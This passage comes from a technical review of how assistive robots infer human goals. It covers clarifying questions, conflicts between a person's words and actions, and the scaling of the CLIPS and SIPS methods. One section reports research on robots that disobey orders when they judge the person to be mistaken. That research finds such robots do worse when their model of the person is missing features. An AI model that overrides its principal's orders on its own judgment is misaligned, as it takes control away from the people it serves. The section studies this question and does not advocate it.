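These gains are small for a robot that interrupts people at nearly a third of their steps. The system that always asked was guaranteed to ask the right question, so its results give a rough upper limit on how much questions of this kind could help. It identified goals only a few points more accurately than the system that just watched. When people switched between goals and the sensors were unreliable, D4GR did slightly worse than the system that just watched, partly because it asked about irrelevant actions.

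D4GR also asked questions about as often with 80% reliable sensors as with 99% reliable ones. This may be because it earns points for catching mistakes rather than for reducing its uncertainty about the goal. By this scoring, too, many of its questions seem to have been unnecessary, since its penalties outweighed its rewards.

The study demonstrated the system with a small robot called Kuri and a real person, but did not test it on people with cognitive impairments. The assumption that 99% of answers are correct is especially doubtful for them, because someone who has forgotten the soap may also misremember what they just did.

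### When a question is worth its cost

A designer can calculate how much an answer would improve the robot's chance of success instead of setting the points by hand. *MIGU* (Lu, Xiao and Hsu, 2026) does this for a robot that interprets speech and pointing. Like REVOIR, the robot asks only if the expected benefit outweighs the penalty for asking. It calculates the expected reward for acting as the probability that its best guess is correct times the reward for success.

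In one trial, the two likeliest bottles had probabilities of 0.54 and 0.41. The robot ignores the remaining 5%, which raises the first probability to 0.57. A yes-or-no question that distinguishes the two bottles would raise the chance of success from 0.57 to 1, if the person answers correctly. The question is therefore worth asking if the penalty for asking it is less than 43% of the reward.

Questions increased the share of successful plans from 83.3% to 91.7%. But with only eight tasks and three attempts at each, that is just two more successes out of 24.

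Ghose and colleagues also account for how annoying repeated questions can be. Their cooking robot measures its uncertainty by the entropy of its goal probabilities, which is 0 when the robot is certain of the goal and highest when all the goals are equally likely. It asks a question when the entropy, divided by its maximum, exceeds a penalty for interrupting, which is high just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum.

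Suppose the cost starts at 0.9 and falls by 0.1 per step to a minimum of 0.4. If four dishes have probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 68% of its maximum, so the robot waits until the third step after its last question to ask another.

In 967 simulated cooking sessions, the robot's best guess was right 57.5% of the time without questions and 75% or 79% with them, depending on the language model. It asked roughly two questions per session. The robot decides whether to ask based only on how uncertain it is, so it can interrupt to settle a detail that would not change what it does next. Lu and colleagues' rule avoids such questions when the robot is making a single choice of object.

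HINT-Blimp flies toward its best guess of the person's goal and never asks whether the guess is right. If the guess is wrong, the person can push the blimp again. This works because a slow, soft robot can change course without doing harm. A robot that is about to pour a drink or cut something has more reason to ask first.

### What each system needs in advance

| | Goals | Vocabulary | Model of the task |
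|---|---|---|---|
| HINT-Blimp | The positions of three or eight destinations | "Left", "right", "straight" and "back" | A family of paths to each destination |
| D4GR | Three kitchen tasks or five words to spell | Eight words, such as "yeah" and "nope", and one question template | Every step of every task, its effects, and how reliable the sensors are |
| Ghose and colleagues' cooking robot | None in the open-ended version | Ordinary language | The possible cooking actions and their effects |

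HINT-Blimp is the easiest of the three to set up in a new room, since someone only has to enter the destinations and make sure cameras can track the robot. It doesn't need a map of the obstacles because the person steers around them. But it could not interpret "Go to the window", even if the window were one of the destinations entered.

D4GR can follow longer activities, but someone has to write out the steps as a tree first. If a person makes tea in a way the tree doesn't include, the robot may treat it as a mistake and interrupt to correct them. Idrees and colleagues hope to let the robot adapt the tree to each person through conversation.

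The cooking robot uses a language model to propose dishes and score how well each fits the person's words and actions, so it doesn't need a fixed list of goals. The scores come from the model's general knowledge, so nobody has to write out recipes, but the scores vary and are hard to inspect. In three trials with real people, the robot took 12 to 14 seconds to compute each step, about as long as D4GR took in the simulated kitchen.

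## When a speaker's words and actions point to different goals

In most of the examples so far, words and actions favor the same goal, or each rules out goals that the other leaves open. But they can also conflict. A person in a maze might ask a robot for the red key, which helps in reaching gem A, while walking steadily toward the blue door, which leads to gem B. Bayes' rule still gives a probability for each goal, but how much the robot should trust those probabilities depends on why the person's words and actions conflict.

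### What multiplication does with a conflict

Suppose the person is equally likely at first to want either gem. The request is 20 times as probable if they want gem A, and the walk is 50 times as probable if they want gem B. The table uses invented likelihoods with these ratios.

| Goal | Words | Actions | Product | Posterior | Posterior if actions have an evidence weight of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
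| Gem A | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| Gem B | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.71 | 0.26 |

Under plain Bayes, gem B is favored by 50 to 20. The last column gives the actions an evidence weight of one half by taking the square root of their likelihoods. The actions then favor gem B by only about 7 to 1, so gem A, which the words favor, becomes more likely. The same happens at any weight below about 0.77. Bayes' rule always uses a weight of 1, which is correct if the models of speech and movement are correct. A designer who suspects that one of the models is wrong has no such rule for choosing the weight.

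The posterior also doesn't show how poorly both goals fit, because rescaling the products to add up to 1 hides how small they were. If the person had asked for the blue key instead, the product for gem B might have been 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which is 20 times the 0.005 in the table.

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes the same problem for robots that learn what someone wants from two sources. For example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. With high confidence, a method that learns from language may infer that she prefers toast, and one that learns from choices that she prefers cake. At least one of these confident inferences is wrong, and multiplying the two likelihoods does not show which.

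### How small steps add up against one sentence

In the table, the whole walk is a single piece of evidence. If each step counts separately, a long walk can outweigh a clear request, as the cook's further steps outweighed the word "Italian". Ten steps that each favor gem B by 1.5 to 1 together favor it by about 58 to 1. Eight such steps are enough to outweigh a request that favors gem A by 20 to 1.

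This would be correct if the person made a fresh decision at every step. More often, people decide where to go and then walk there, so one mistaken decision affects the whole route. The formula then counts the same mistake ten times, just as it overcounts correlated cues from one badly placed camera. An evidence weight of one half only delays the problem, because it then takes fifteen steps rather than eight to outweigh the request.

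A fixed budget, like the one *HINT-Blimp* (Koley, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026) gives each push, would stop the growth. But it would also discard information, because someone who walks a long way toward gem B, past several turnings to gem A, has given more evidence than someone who takes a single step.

Standing still can also mislead the model. Ying and colleagues report this only anecdotally, but their action costs could explain it. Suppose gem A requires the person to walk on at once, while gem B requires them to wait for the robot to open a door. In this simplified example, the person can only wait, at a cost of 0.6, or move one square, at a cost of 1. If they want gem A, each wait adds 0.6 to the total cost. If they want gem B, stepping away and back instead of waiting twice adds 0.8.

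With a β of 1, the Boltzmann formula gives waiting a probability of 0.35 if the person's goal is gem A and 0.69 if it is gem B. Each idle turn therefore favors gem B by almost 2 to 1, and five idle turns favor it by about 28 to 1. But the person may only have been thinking, or watching to see whether the robot had understood.

CLIPS estimates β along with the goal, which limits this effect but doesn't remove it. Carelessness could explain why a person who wants gem A stays idle, but even a careless person with two options waits only about half the time. A very careful person who wants gem B would wait every time, so each idle turn can still favor gem B by about 2 to 1.

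### Causes of conflict

Words and actions can disagree for many reasons, and the best response to one may be the worst response to another:

| Cause | Example | Sensible response | Can CLIPS represent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip of the tongue | The person says "red" but means "blue". | Follow the actions. | Only indirectly, through the language model's probability for the wrong word |
| Clumsy action | The person takes a wrong turn. | Follow the words. | Yes, through β |
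| Changed goal | The person asks for the red key, then notices that gem B is closer. | Follow the latest evidence. | No, the goal stays fixed |
| False belief | The person thinks the blue door leads to gem A. | Help with gem A and correct the mistake. | No, the plan starts from the true state of the maze |
| Action costlier than assumed | The person avoids the short route because it involves more lifting. | Revise the costs. | Partly, through a few alternative sets of costs |
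| Insincerity | The person asks for the red key just to keep the robot busy. | It depends on the motive. | No, every request describes part of the plan |
| Missing goal | The person wants to open every door and does not care about gems. | Ask an open question. | No, the list of goals is closed |

Clumsy action is the cause that CLIPS represents best, though an inefficient route still misled it in one grid puzzle.

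Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used the alternative costs only in the puzzle grid. In the simulated home, they used a single set of costs and a more flexible model of speech, in which the person could ask the robot to fetch everything still missing, even when sharing the work would have been more efficient.

Other models include some of the causes that can make a person's words and actions point to different goals. Baker and colleagues let the agent change its goal partway through, and the model in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* infers a person's beliefs together with their goal. When a designer knows roughly how often a cause occurs, including it in the model is better than picking an evidence weight.

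Suppose one walk in ten heads for the wrong gem from start to finish because the person misremembers the maze. However many steps the person takes, the walk can then never favor gem B by more than 9 to 1. If the person's request favors gem A by 20 to 1, the probability of gem A stays at or above 0.69. A study could measure how often people make this mistake, whereas a weight of one half is arbitrary.

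### The case for following the words

People usually know their own goals, and they address their requests to the robot, while most of their movements are not meant to communicate anything. A robot that overrides a clear request takes control away from the person, and it may do so because its model is flawed.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies when overriding an order leads to a better outcome. In each round of its game, a person orders a robot to take an action, and the robot decides whether to comply. The person knows their own preferences but sometimes gives a poor order. The robot never sees the person act, so it has to learn the preferences from the orders. A conflict here is therefore between the latest order and the preferences that all the orders together suggest.

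If the robot's model of the person is right, acting on its average estimate of their preferences is never worse, in expectation, than obeying, and it is better unless the person always gives the best order. For example, if someone who has ordered decaf every evening for a month orders regular coffee, the robot may be right to suspect a slip. The robot gains this advantage only by sometimes disobeying. Once it has learned the person's preferences, it follows an order only when that order is best. It eventually gains more with careless people, but takes longer to learn what they want.

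These results depend on the robot's model including what the person might care about. For example, the person may have ordered regular coffee because they have to drive home late, but the robot's model doesn't include driving. Milli and colleagues simulated this by leaving out of the robot's model some of the features that determined the person's preferences. The robot then disobeyed more often than it should have, and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features was much safer, since the robot became more obedient and still ended up with the full advantage.

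Milli and colleagues proved that a wrong assumption about the person's rationality doesn't change the actions of a robot that uses the best-fitting estimate of the preferences and ignores its prior. The error multiplies all the estimated preferences by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. The error can change the actions of a fully Bayesian robot, because the assumed rationality determines how strongly the person's orders outweigh the prior. It could also change the actions of a robot that combines speech with movement, because an error about only one of them changes how much weight it gets relative to the other.

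Milli and colleagues also propose a way for the robot to notice that it is missing features. The robot obeys every order for the first ten rounds. After each order, it calculates what it would have done if that order had been its only evidence. If it uses the best-fitting estimate of the person's preferences, the calculated action should nearly always match the order, because some set of preferences can usually explain a single choice.

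Suppose, however, that the robot's model only allows the value of a coffee to rise or fall in proportion to its size. The best coffee is then always the smallest or the largest, so no preferences in the model can explain an order for a medium one. If the robot often receives orders that its model can't explain, it remains obedient. In simulations, checking for such orders improved the results when the model was missing features and didn't worsen them when no features were missing.

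Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now they should err on the side of obedience. This advice is harder to apply to ordinary speech, because a robot has to infer what a request means before it can obey it. Each order in their game names exactly one action, but "Get me the red key" is ambiguous if there are three red keys. In the tests of CLIPS, the literal listeners, which relied on the words alone, found only about half of the right keys and doors.

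A newer benchmark, *When Robots Say No* (2025), is about robots disobeying on ethical grounds, which can happen even when the robot knows exactly what the person wants.

### The case for trusting behavior

Walking across a maze takes more time and effort than saying something, so people are unlikely to do it unless they want something at the end. What a person does after making a request can also show that they have changed their mind. If Alice regularly eats cake and asked for avocado toast only to impress her friends, the cake is better evidence of what she likes.

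But Krasheninnikov and colleagues give an equally plausible explanation that favors her words. Alice may want to start eating healthily but choose cake in moments of weakness. Her request would then be better evidence of what she wants help with than the cake, which would only show what tempts her.

How much behavior should count also depends on how reliably people act on their goals. In the earlier example of a person between two doors, starting in the wrong direction wastes two steps. Suppose the person says something that favors the door on the right by 20 to 1, then takes one step to the left.

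| β | How strongly the step favors the left door | Probability of the left door after both words and step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 55 to 1 | 0.73 |

Changing β from 0.5 to 2 reverses the conclusion drawn from the same words and the same step. β affects how much a source counts, as an evidence weight does. Unlike an evidence weight, β describes how people behave, so researchers can estimate it from data.

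Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether fitting a separate β for each kind of feedback helps a robot. The three kinds were demonstrations of a task, choices between two routes, and decisions about when to stop the robot. In their simulations, a person first gave feedback five times on each of four reward functions that the robot already knew. The robot chose the β that best explained this feedback, then used it to infer an unknown reward function from five new responses.

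When the simulated person was very careless, using the fitted β gave much better results than using the common default of 1, and almost the same results as using the true value. Setting β too high did far more harm than setting it too low.

Under the formula, if a person's choice is worse than the best option by d, its likelihood under the true goal is at most exp(−βd). When d is 2, this limit is 0.37 for a β of 0.5 but only 0.018 for a β of 2. A robot that assumes too high a β may therefore nearly rule out the right goal after one mistake. If the person makes no mistakes, assuming a low β still leaves the true goal among those that fit best, though the robot is less sure of it.

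Fitting β also helped with some systematic mistakes. It improved the results for simulated people who thought only about the near future and for those who paid attention only to the most intense moments of an experience, but not for those who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. β describes how often people make mistakes, so adjusting it cannot always correct for a consistent tendency to err in one direction.

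Ghosal and colleagues also found that behavior is not always the most informative evidence, even if people are equally rational in every kind of feedback. The robot learned most from demonstrations when people were highly rational (high β), but choices between two routes were more useful when β was low. A careless person who is free to do anything will often do something uninformative, whereas the robot can pick two routes so that even a noisy choice between them is informative.

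Seven people then gave demonstrations and choices in the same kind of grid. Ghosal and colleagues deliberately gave the participants slippery controls to make the demonstrations difficult. Fitting β improved what the robot learned from the demonstrations but made little difference for the choices, which people made almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the robot could decide which kind of feedback to request.

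The study with people was small and none of the feedback was speech, but it gives a good reason not to trust behavior by default, because an action's reliability depends on how hard it is to perform. CLIPS estimates β for movement but has no equivalent for speech. The weight given to a request depends on the language model's probabilities, which nobody fitted to how often people misspeak.

A designer could measure both kinds of error by giving people known goals and recording what they say and do. Ghosal and colleagues used known goals in this way, though they acknowledge that doing so may be difficult in some settings.

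### Treating the conflict as a sign of a wrong model

Krasheninnikov and colleagues treat such a conflict as evidence that at least one model is wrong. They argue that a robot should then become less certain, instead of letting one source override the other.

In one example, an assistant has to book a flight for Alice. She says she wants the shortest flight, but she has usually chosen cheap ones.

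| Flight | Price | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | 9 hours |
| 2 | $2 | 5 hours |
| 3 | $6 | 2 hours |
| 4 | $9 | 1 hour |

Alice's words point to flight 4, but her past choices point to flight 1. If the assistant added the two inferred reward functions, it would value an hour and a dollar equally and book flight 2, which neither her words nor her past choices support. Krasheninnikov and colleagues would have the assistant treat all four flights as possible and check with Alice before booking.

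Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) starts with two conflicting reward functions. It simulates behavior that follows one of them part of the time and the other the rest of the time, then finds a single reward function that would explain the mixture. Repeating this with different proportions gives a range of reward functions. On average, following any of these provably does no worse than following the worse of the original two.

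One test of MIRD used a small simulated kitchen in which one source strongly favored cake and the other toast. Both dishes need dough, but a robot that turns the last of the flour into dough can no longer make pasta, which both sources mildly favored. The robot should make dough and wait for more information if at least one source is right about the main dish, but save the flour if both could be wrong. It made the dough when using MIRD and saved the flour when using a broader version of the method.

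This illustrates the main difficulty with making a robot doubt its sources more, which is that it can recover from more kinds of error but gets less done. In another test, both versions were the least likely of the methods to let one source overwhelm the other, but they occasionally did nothing when making dough would have been safe. The kitchen was a toy example, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues did not test how well a robot could resolve the conflict by asking.

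A conflict can also mean that the person's goal is not among the robot's hypotheses. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use β to detect this. Their robot estimates β separately under each hypothesis about what the person wants. If one hypothesis is right, the person's behavior should look fairly rational under it. If the behavior looks careless under every hypothesis, the right one is probably missing.

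Twelve people guided a robot arm that was carrying a cup of coffee. The robot's model allowed for people caring about efficient movement, the distance from the table and the distance from a laptop. When participants steered the cup away from the laptop, β was high for the correct hypothesis in 10 of the 12 demonstrations. It was low under every hypothesis when they steered the cup away from their own bodies, a goal the model could not represent.

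The test failed when a wrong hypothesis happened to fit. With a different starting position, some of the routes that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Other participants took routes that did not avoid the laptop, and combining all the demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence. Bobu and colleagues warn that false matches become more common with more hypotheses, because one of them will probably fit almost any behavior. The method also cannot distinguish a missing goal from a wrong model of how people act.

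Bobu and colleagues suggest several ways to respond to a low β. A robot working jointly with a person could stop and ask. A robot that receives occasional corrections could ignore the ones it cannot explain. A robot that plans under uncertainty could give more weight to the parts of the task it understands best.

In a test of a version of the second response, 12 other participants pushed the robot's arm to correct it. The robot compared each push with the gentlest one that would have had the same effect on the features it knew about. If a person pushed hard to turn the cup upright and the robot knew only about height, most of the effort seemed wasted. The robot therefore gave the push a low β and learned little from it.

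When the corrections concerned something the robot could not represent, this method brought the robot significantly closer to the desired behavior than a fixed β did. When the robot could represent the relevant feature, the two methods performed about equally well. Participants also reported less unintended learning with this method, but they did not feel that the robot understood them significantly better. This is expected, because ignoring a correction prevents unintended learning but does not teach the robot what the person wanted.

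The test would miss some conflicts between words and actions. In the gem example, the walk fits gem B well, so β would be high under that goal and the robot would not detect that the request for the red key doesn't fit. To catch such conflicts, the robot would have to check whether any single goal explains both the words and the actions, perhaps by comparing the highest product, 0.005, with the 0.1 typical when they agree.

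If the robot asks, it doesn't need to know the right evidence weight. Suppose helping with the wrong gem scores 10 points less than helping with the right one. Under plain Bayes, a robot that acted without asking would go for gem B and lose 2.9 points on average. With a weight of one half on the actions, it would go for gem A and lose 2.6. A question that takes away 1 point and gets a correct answer is worth asking in both cases, even though the more likely gem is different in each.

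A system that overcounts evidence may still fail to ask a question. After 30 steps that each favor gem B by 1.5 to 1, the odds for gem B are about 9,600 to 1 even with the request included, so asking seems pointless. REVOIR and Lu and colleagues' robot, both from 2026, weigh the benefits of a question against its drawbacks, so their decisions depend on the accuracy of the probabilities they start from.

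Asking a question also doesn't resolve every kind of conflict. It works well for a slip of the tongue or a change of mind, but someone who wrongly believes that the red key opens the blue door will answer "yes" when the robot asks whether they want the red key. Asking "What are you trying to reach?" would reveal more and let the person name a goal that is not on the robot's list.

### How people weigh what they hear against what they see

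Young children take a speaker's knowledge into account when evidence contradicts what the speaker said. In *Children's Causal Inferences From Conflicting Testimony and Observations*, Bridgers and colleagues (2016) had an adult tell 4-year-olds which of two blocks was better at activating a machine. The adult either claimed to know or was only guessing. The children then saw evidence from the machine that favored the other block. They were more inclined to side with the adult when the adult had claimed to know.

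This is consistent with Bayes' rule, since a statement from someone who knows the answer is stronger evidence. But the case differs from goal inference in two ways. The adult was describing a machine, which they could easily be wrong about, whereas people are rarely ignorant of their own goals. The contradictory evidence also came from the machine, whereas in goal inference it comes from the speaker's own behavior.

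The experiment's result therefore applies best to mistakes about how to reach a goal. If someone asks for the red key to open a door and the robot can see that the door is blue, the robot should consider how well the person knows the maze. The result applies less well to someone who asks for one gem but walks toward another.

Bohn and colleagues' picture-book game comes closer, because all of its evidence concerned what a speaker wanted, and in half of the conditions the pieces of evidence conflicted. But the speaker's actions never contradicted its own request, so the children had no reason to suspect a slip or a lie.

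CLIPS and the earlier team model closely matched human judgments, but this gives no direct evidence about whether people would bring the red key or follow the speaker to the blue door. In both studies, the researchers wrote instructions to go with a sequence of actions toward the same goal. The instructions could be vague or incomplete, but the researchers did not design them to contradict the actions.

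## Why exact inference has stayed in small symbolic environments

CLIPS performs exact inference in the sense that it gives a probability to every hypothesis on its list, rather than to a random sample of them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran it in a puzzle grid with four goals and in a simulated home with 6 or 12 goals, depending on the scenario. The method therefore works outside mazes, but the researchers still described the home in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a symbolic notation that specifies what each action requires and changes. This notation represents a fork, for example, as little more than a type and a location.

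Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that checking every hypothesis stops working when there are too many goals, plans and commands. Each adds to the computation in a different way.

### One planner for every goal

The Boltzmann formula compares the action a person took with every other action they could have taken. CLIPS therefore has to estimate the remaining cost after each possible action, separately for every hypothesis. In the grid, four gems and four sets of action costs make 16 hypotheses, each with its own planner.

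Each planner starts a search from every state that the pair could reach next, and each search can examine up to 2¹⁸, or 262,144, states. With five possible next states, the limit is about 1.3 million states per planner and 21 million for all 16. The planners may have to search again at the next step.

In practice, planning usually takes much less computation, because a search stops when it reaches the goal or meets a path that an earlier search found. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also removed useless actions, such as picking up keys not needed to reach the gem, and gave the planner a minimum estimate of the work left. With these shortcuts, planning ran in close to real time at most steps.

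The 33 possible values of β raise the number of combinations from 16 to 528, but they add little computation. The planner calculates the costs once, and the formula then applies each β to those same costs.

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) gives a general upper limit on the computation that exact inference needs. The limit is proportional to G × B × T, where G is the number of goals, B is the search budget and T is the number of observed steps. Doubling the number of goals only doubles this limit, but the number of goals can itself grow very quickly. The table-setting scenario has 12 goals because the person wants one to four places in one of three styles. If the person could want zero to four each of plates, forks, knives and bowls, with each number chosen separately, there would be 625 combinations. With ten kinds of item, there would be nearly 10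 million.

### Why search did not work in the home

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues first tried the grid's search method in the simulated home. A large search budget made the delays unpredictable, while a small one made the cost estimates unstable, and the Boltzmann formula magnifies errors in those estimates.

Suppose two actions each leave an agent 10 steps from its goal, but a search that stops early estimates 7 steps for one of them. With a β of 1, the formula makes that action about 20 times as probable as the other. A three-step planning error can therefore affect the inferred goal as much as a clear spoken request.

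The formula used instead of a search adds up the items and movements still needed, so it is fast and its errors are more consistent. It works because fetching items for a table is a simple task. A task such as cooking, where the order of the steps matters, would need a new formula. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope to use general-purpose estimates from planning research instead.

### Counting the possible commands

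Speech adds a cost of its own. CLIPS considers every formal command that a plan could have produced, and a command can combine up to three actions in the grid or four in the home. The number of combinations rises steeply with the number of upcoming actions that a person might mention:

| Actions worth mentioning | Combinations of up to three | Combinations of up to four |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 175 | 385 |
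| 50 | 20,875 | 251,175 |

CLIPS sends only some of these to the language model. In the grid, it discards commands with more than two types of action, commands in which the speaker does everything, and commands in which one action depends on another, such as picking up a key and then handing it over. It also removes duplicates, which are common because commands describe objects instead of naming them. If a table still needs four plates, four forks, four knives and four bowls, there are 2,516 combinations of one to four items, but only 69 if items of the same kind count as identical.

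The language model then scores the utterance against each remaining command. The score does not depend on the goal, so CLIPS can reuse it for every plan that could have led to that command. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues sent the commands to the model in a batch, which saves time, but the model still has to process each one.

Discarding commands also limits which utterances CLIPS can interpret. "I'm getting the red key" is useful evidence about a person's goal, but no command in the grid matches it, because the speaker performs the only action it describes. In the home, a request for three forks and three knives involves six items, but a command can list only four. The language model may still rate the request as a reasonably good match for a shorter command, but no command covers all six items.

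### What people supplied by hand

Much of what CLIPS knows about each environment came from its designers:

| | Puzzle grid | Simulated home |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the world | How keys, doors and gems work | Where items are and how to move them |
| Possible goals | Four gems | 6 or 12 arrangements of items |
| Actions worth mentioning | Picking up keys, handing them over, unlocking doors | Picking up items |
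| Details worth mentioning | Color | Type of item |
| Minimum estimate of remaining work | Based on the keys and doors each gem requires | Based on the items and movements still needed |

The designers also chose the action costs, the initial expectations about β, and the examples that show the language model how commands become sentences.

Some of these choices are easy to overlook because they suit the test problems. The commands in the grid can describe a key only by its color. If someone asked for "the key nearest to you", the word "nearest" would not make one blue key more likely than another to be the one they meant. A designer could add distance to the details a command can include, but would also have to add size, position and anything else that people mention.

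Software could take over part of this work. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest learning which actions people mention from recorded speech, or estimating which actions are most distinctive of a goal. Someone who wants to reveal the goal has more reason to mention a distinctive action than one that every plan includes.

### Whether the language models are still available

CLIPS needs a language model that gives the probability of a given sentence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wanted base models for this because their probabilities are more spread out. One version of the literal listener considers more commands than CLIPS does, so for that version they instead used text-davinci-002, a model with further training that put more of the probability on the commands that seemed right. When OpenAI withdrew that model, they imitated it by running the base model davinci-002 at a temperature of 0.5.

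Temperature controls how spread out a language model's probabilities are. A value of 0.5 squares the probability of each possible next piece of text and rescales them, so odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1. This is close to giving speech an evidence weight of 2. The choice of language model therefore also affects how much a person's words count relative to their movements.

The original models are disappearing. In *GPT-4 API general availability*, OpenAI named davinci-002 as the replacement for curie, which CLIPS used in the grid, and said it had no plans to release new models through the same service. *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, an unofficial guide, lists September 28, 2026, for davinci-002's shutdown. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* confirms only that the company is retiring customized versions of the model. The guide suggests GPT-5 mini or GPT-5.4 mini as a replacement, but neither is a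 base model.

Newer OpenAI models also give limited access to their probabilities. According to an error message a developer quotes in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reasoning models do not support them. According to another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, GPT-5.1 did provide them with reasoning turned off, but for text it had generated. CLIPS instead needs the probability of a sentence the person has already said.

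People can still build a similar system without these models. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can calculate the probability of any sentence, and many developers of such models release base versions. Curie had only 6.7 billion parameters, so its replacement would not have to be large.

### What a faster computer would not fix

With unlimited computing power, CLIPS could plan for millions of goals, search every route to the end and score every combination of actions. That would remove some of these limits, but others would remain because they concern what the model contains.

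Exact inference gives the right posterior for the model it uses, even if that model fits the person badly. If the person's goal is not on the model's list, inference divides all the probability among the listed goals, and even unlimited computing speed would not fix this. A missing rule causes a similar problem. For example, if a kitchen model has no action for washing a plate, carrying a plate to the sink looks like wasted effort under every goal.

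The two kinds of limit also affect each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discarded some commands partly to keep the number down, and they used a single set of action costs in the home partly to avoid considering several. More computing power would let them restore these possibilities. But adding goals to make the model more realistic increases the computation that inference needs. A longer list of goals also produces more of the false matches that Bobu and colleagues warned about, and faster computation cannot remove them.

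### Faster inference from actions

Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), the method that CLIPS builds on, is the best answer to the concern that inference takes too much computation. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* introduced SIPS in 2020 for observers who see a person's actions but hear nothing.

Earlier methods typically worked out how good each action would be in every state, for every possible goal, before watching anyone. SIPS assumes that people plan only part of the way, act, and then plan again, so the observer can do the same. SIPS extends the partial plan in each particle only when the person reaches the end of that plan or ends up somewhere it did not predict, which means that few plans need extending at most steps.

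This assumption also helps SIPS interpret failures. In one maze, an agent uses its first key on the nearest door and can no longer reach the gem it wants. Someone who planned only a few steps ahead might do this, but someone who had planned the whole route never would. In a pilot study with eight people, SIPS's inferences correlated with the average human answers at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a method that assumes full planning with Boltzmann noise.

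The table compares the average time per observed step for SIPS and for the standard version of that earlier method:

| Environment | Possible goals | SIPS | Earlier method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 2.55 seconds | 0.16 seconds | SIPS 16 times slower |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | 0.86 seconds | 154 seconds | SIPS 179 times faster |
| Block Words | 5 | 4.15 seconds | 63.6 seconds | SIPS 15 times faster |
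| Intrusion Detection | 20 | 28 seconds | 1,069 seconds | SIPS 38 times faster |

Tan describes SIPS as 100 to 1,000 times faster than earlier methods. By this measure, the speedup falls in that range only in the mazes of Doors, Keys & Gems. In those mazes, SIPS needed 3.3 seconds before the first observation and the earlier method needed 3,326, which fits the figure of 1,000. SIPS was slower than the earlier method in Taxi because Taxi has only 125 states, so the earlier method can work out everything in advance quickly.

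The table understates the advantage of SIPS in another respect. The experiment stopped the earlier method after a fixed amount of calculation, when it was still doing no better than guessing in the mazes. SIPS ranked the right gem first 74% of the time. But the earlier method does most of its calculation at the start, and after that it needed only 0.12 seconds per step in the mazes, compared with 0.70 for SIPS. For a robot that will watch people in the same building for years, a long initial calculation could be worthwhile if it gives good answers and the building does not change.

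SIPS has since become much faster. Tan reports speeds of 10 to 75 actions per second on one processor, compared with about one per second in the 2020 maze experiments. However, the 2020 experiments used 10 particles for every goal, so the computation still grew with the number of possible goals.

### Hundreds of goals

A later version, open-ended SIPS, considers only some of the possible goals. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues tested it on a harder form of Block Words, in which someone stacks lettered blocks to spell a word and an observer guesses the word. The blocks in each of the 16 scenarios could spell between 145 and 807 English words.

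Open-ended SIPS guesses words from the letters already in place, then uses inverse planning to check the guesses. If someone has stacked the letters "ink", "pink" is a natural guess. If they then put a T on top of the P, "pink" becomes unlikely, because they would have to take the T off to use the P.

Each guess g receives a weight:

w ∝ P(g) × P(actions | g) / Q(g)

Here Q(g) is the probability of guessing g from the letters. Dividing by it corrects for some words being easier to think of than others. Without this correction, an easy guess would count once for being probable and again for being easy to think of.

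The table shows results with the faster of two planners. The last column shows how much the probability of the true word varied between runs.

| Method | Seconds per action | Average probability of true word | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference over all words | 7.31 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Open-ended SIPS, 2 samples | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Open-ended SIPS, 20 samples | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
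| Open-ended SIPS, 50 samples | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Guessing from letters, 20 samples | 0.001 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

With two samples, open-ended SIPS was about 90 times as fast as exact inference and at least as accurate on average. But the variation between runs was larger than the average, so an assistant could not rely on any one run. With 20 samples, SIPS was much more consistent and still took less than half a second. Its accuracy was similar to that of exact inference, probably because most of the omitted words were poor candidates.

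Sampling can also miss an unusual goal. In one scenario, the word was "chump", but the early moves suggested "jump" or "hump". Exact inference gave "chump" a substantial probability by the tenth action, while the version with two samples mostly missed it until the twelfth and last action. Most of the human participants also missed it until then. In general, participants' guesses resembled those of open-ended SIPS more than those of exact inference. Outside a game, an assistant that has not considered an unusual goal might take an action that ruins it.

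These results are probably the basis for the claim in Tan Zhi-Xuan's 2025 thesis that SIPS scales to hundreds of possible goals. They are good evidence that a long list of goals need not make inference slow. However, the goals came from a fixed dictionary, so the method could never recognize that a person was spelling a name or slang word outside it. The guesses also depended on letter patterns, which have no obvious counterpart in a kitchen.

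The experiments involved no speech either. An assistant that combined open-ended SIPS with CLIPS would still have to match each utterance to many commands. Tan lists scaling CLIPS to richer goals, instructions and environments as future work.

### A newer assistant, still on a grid

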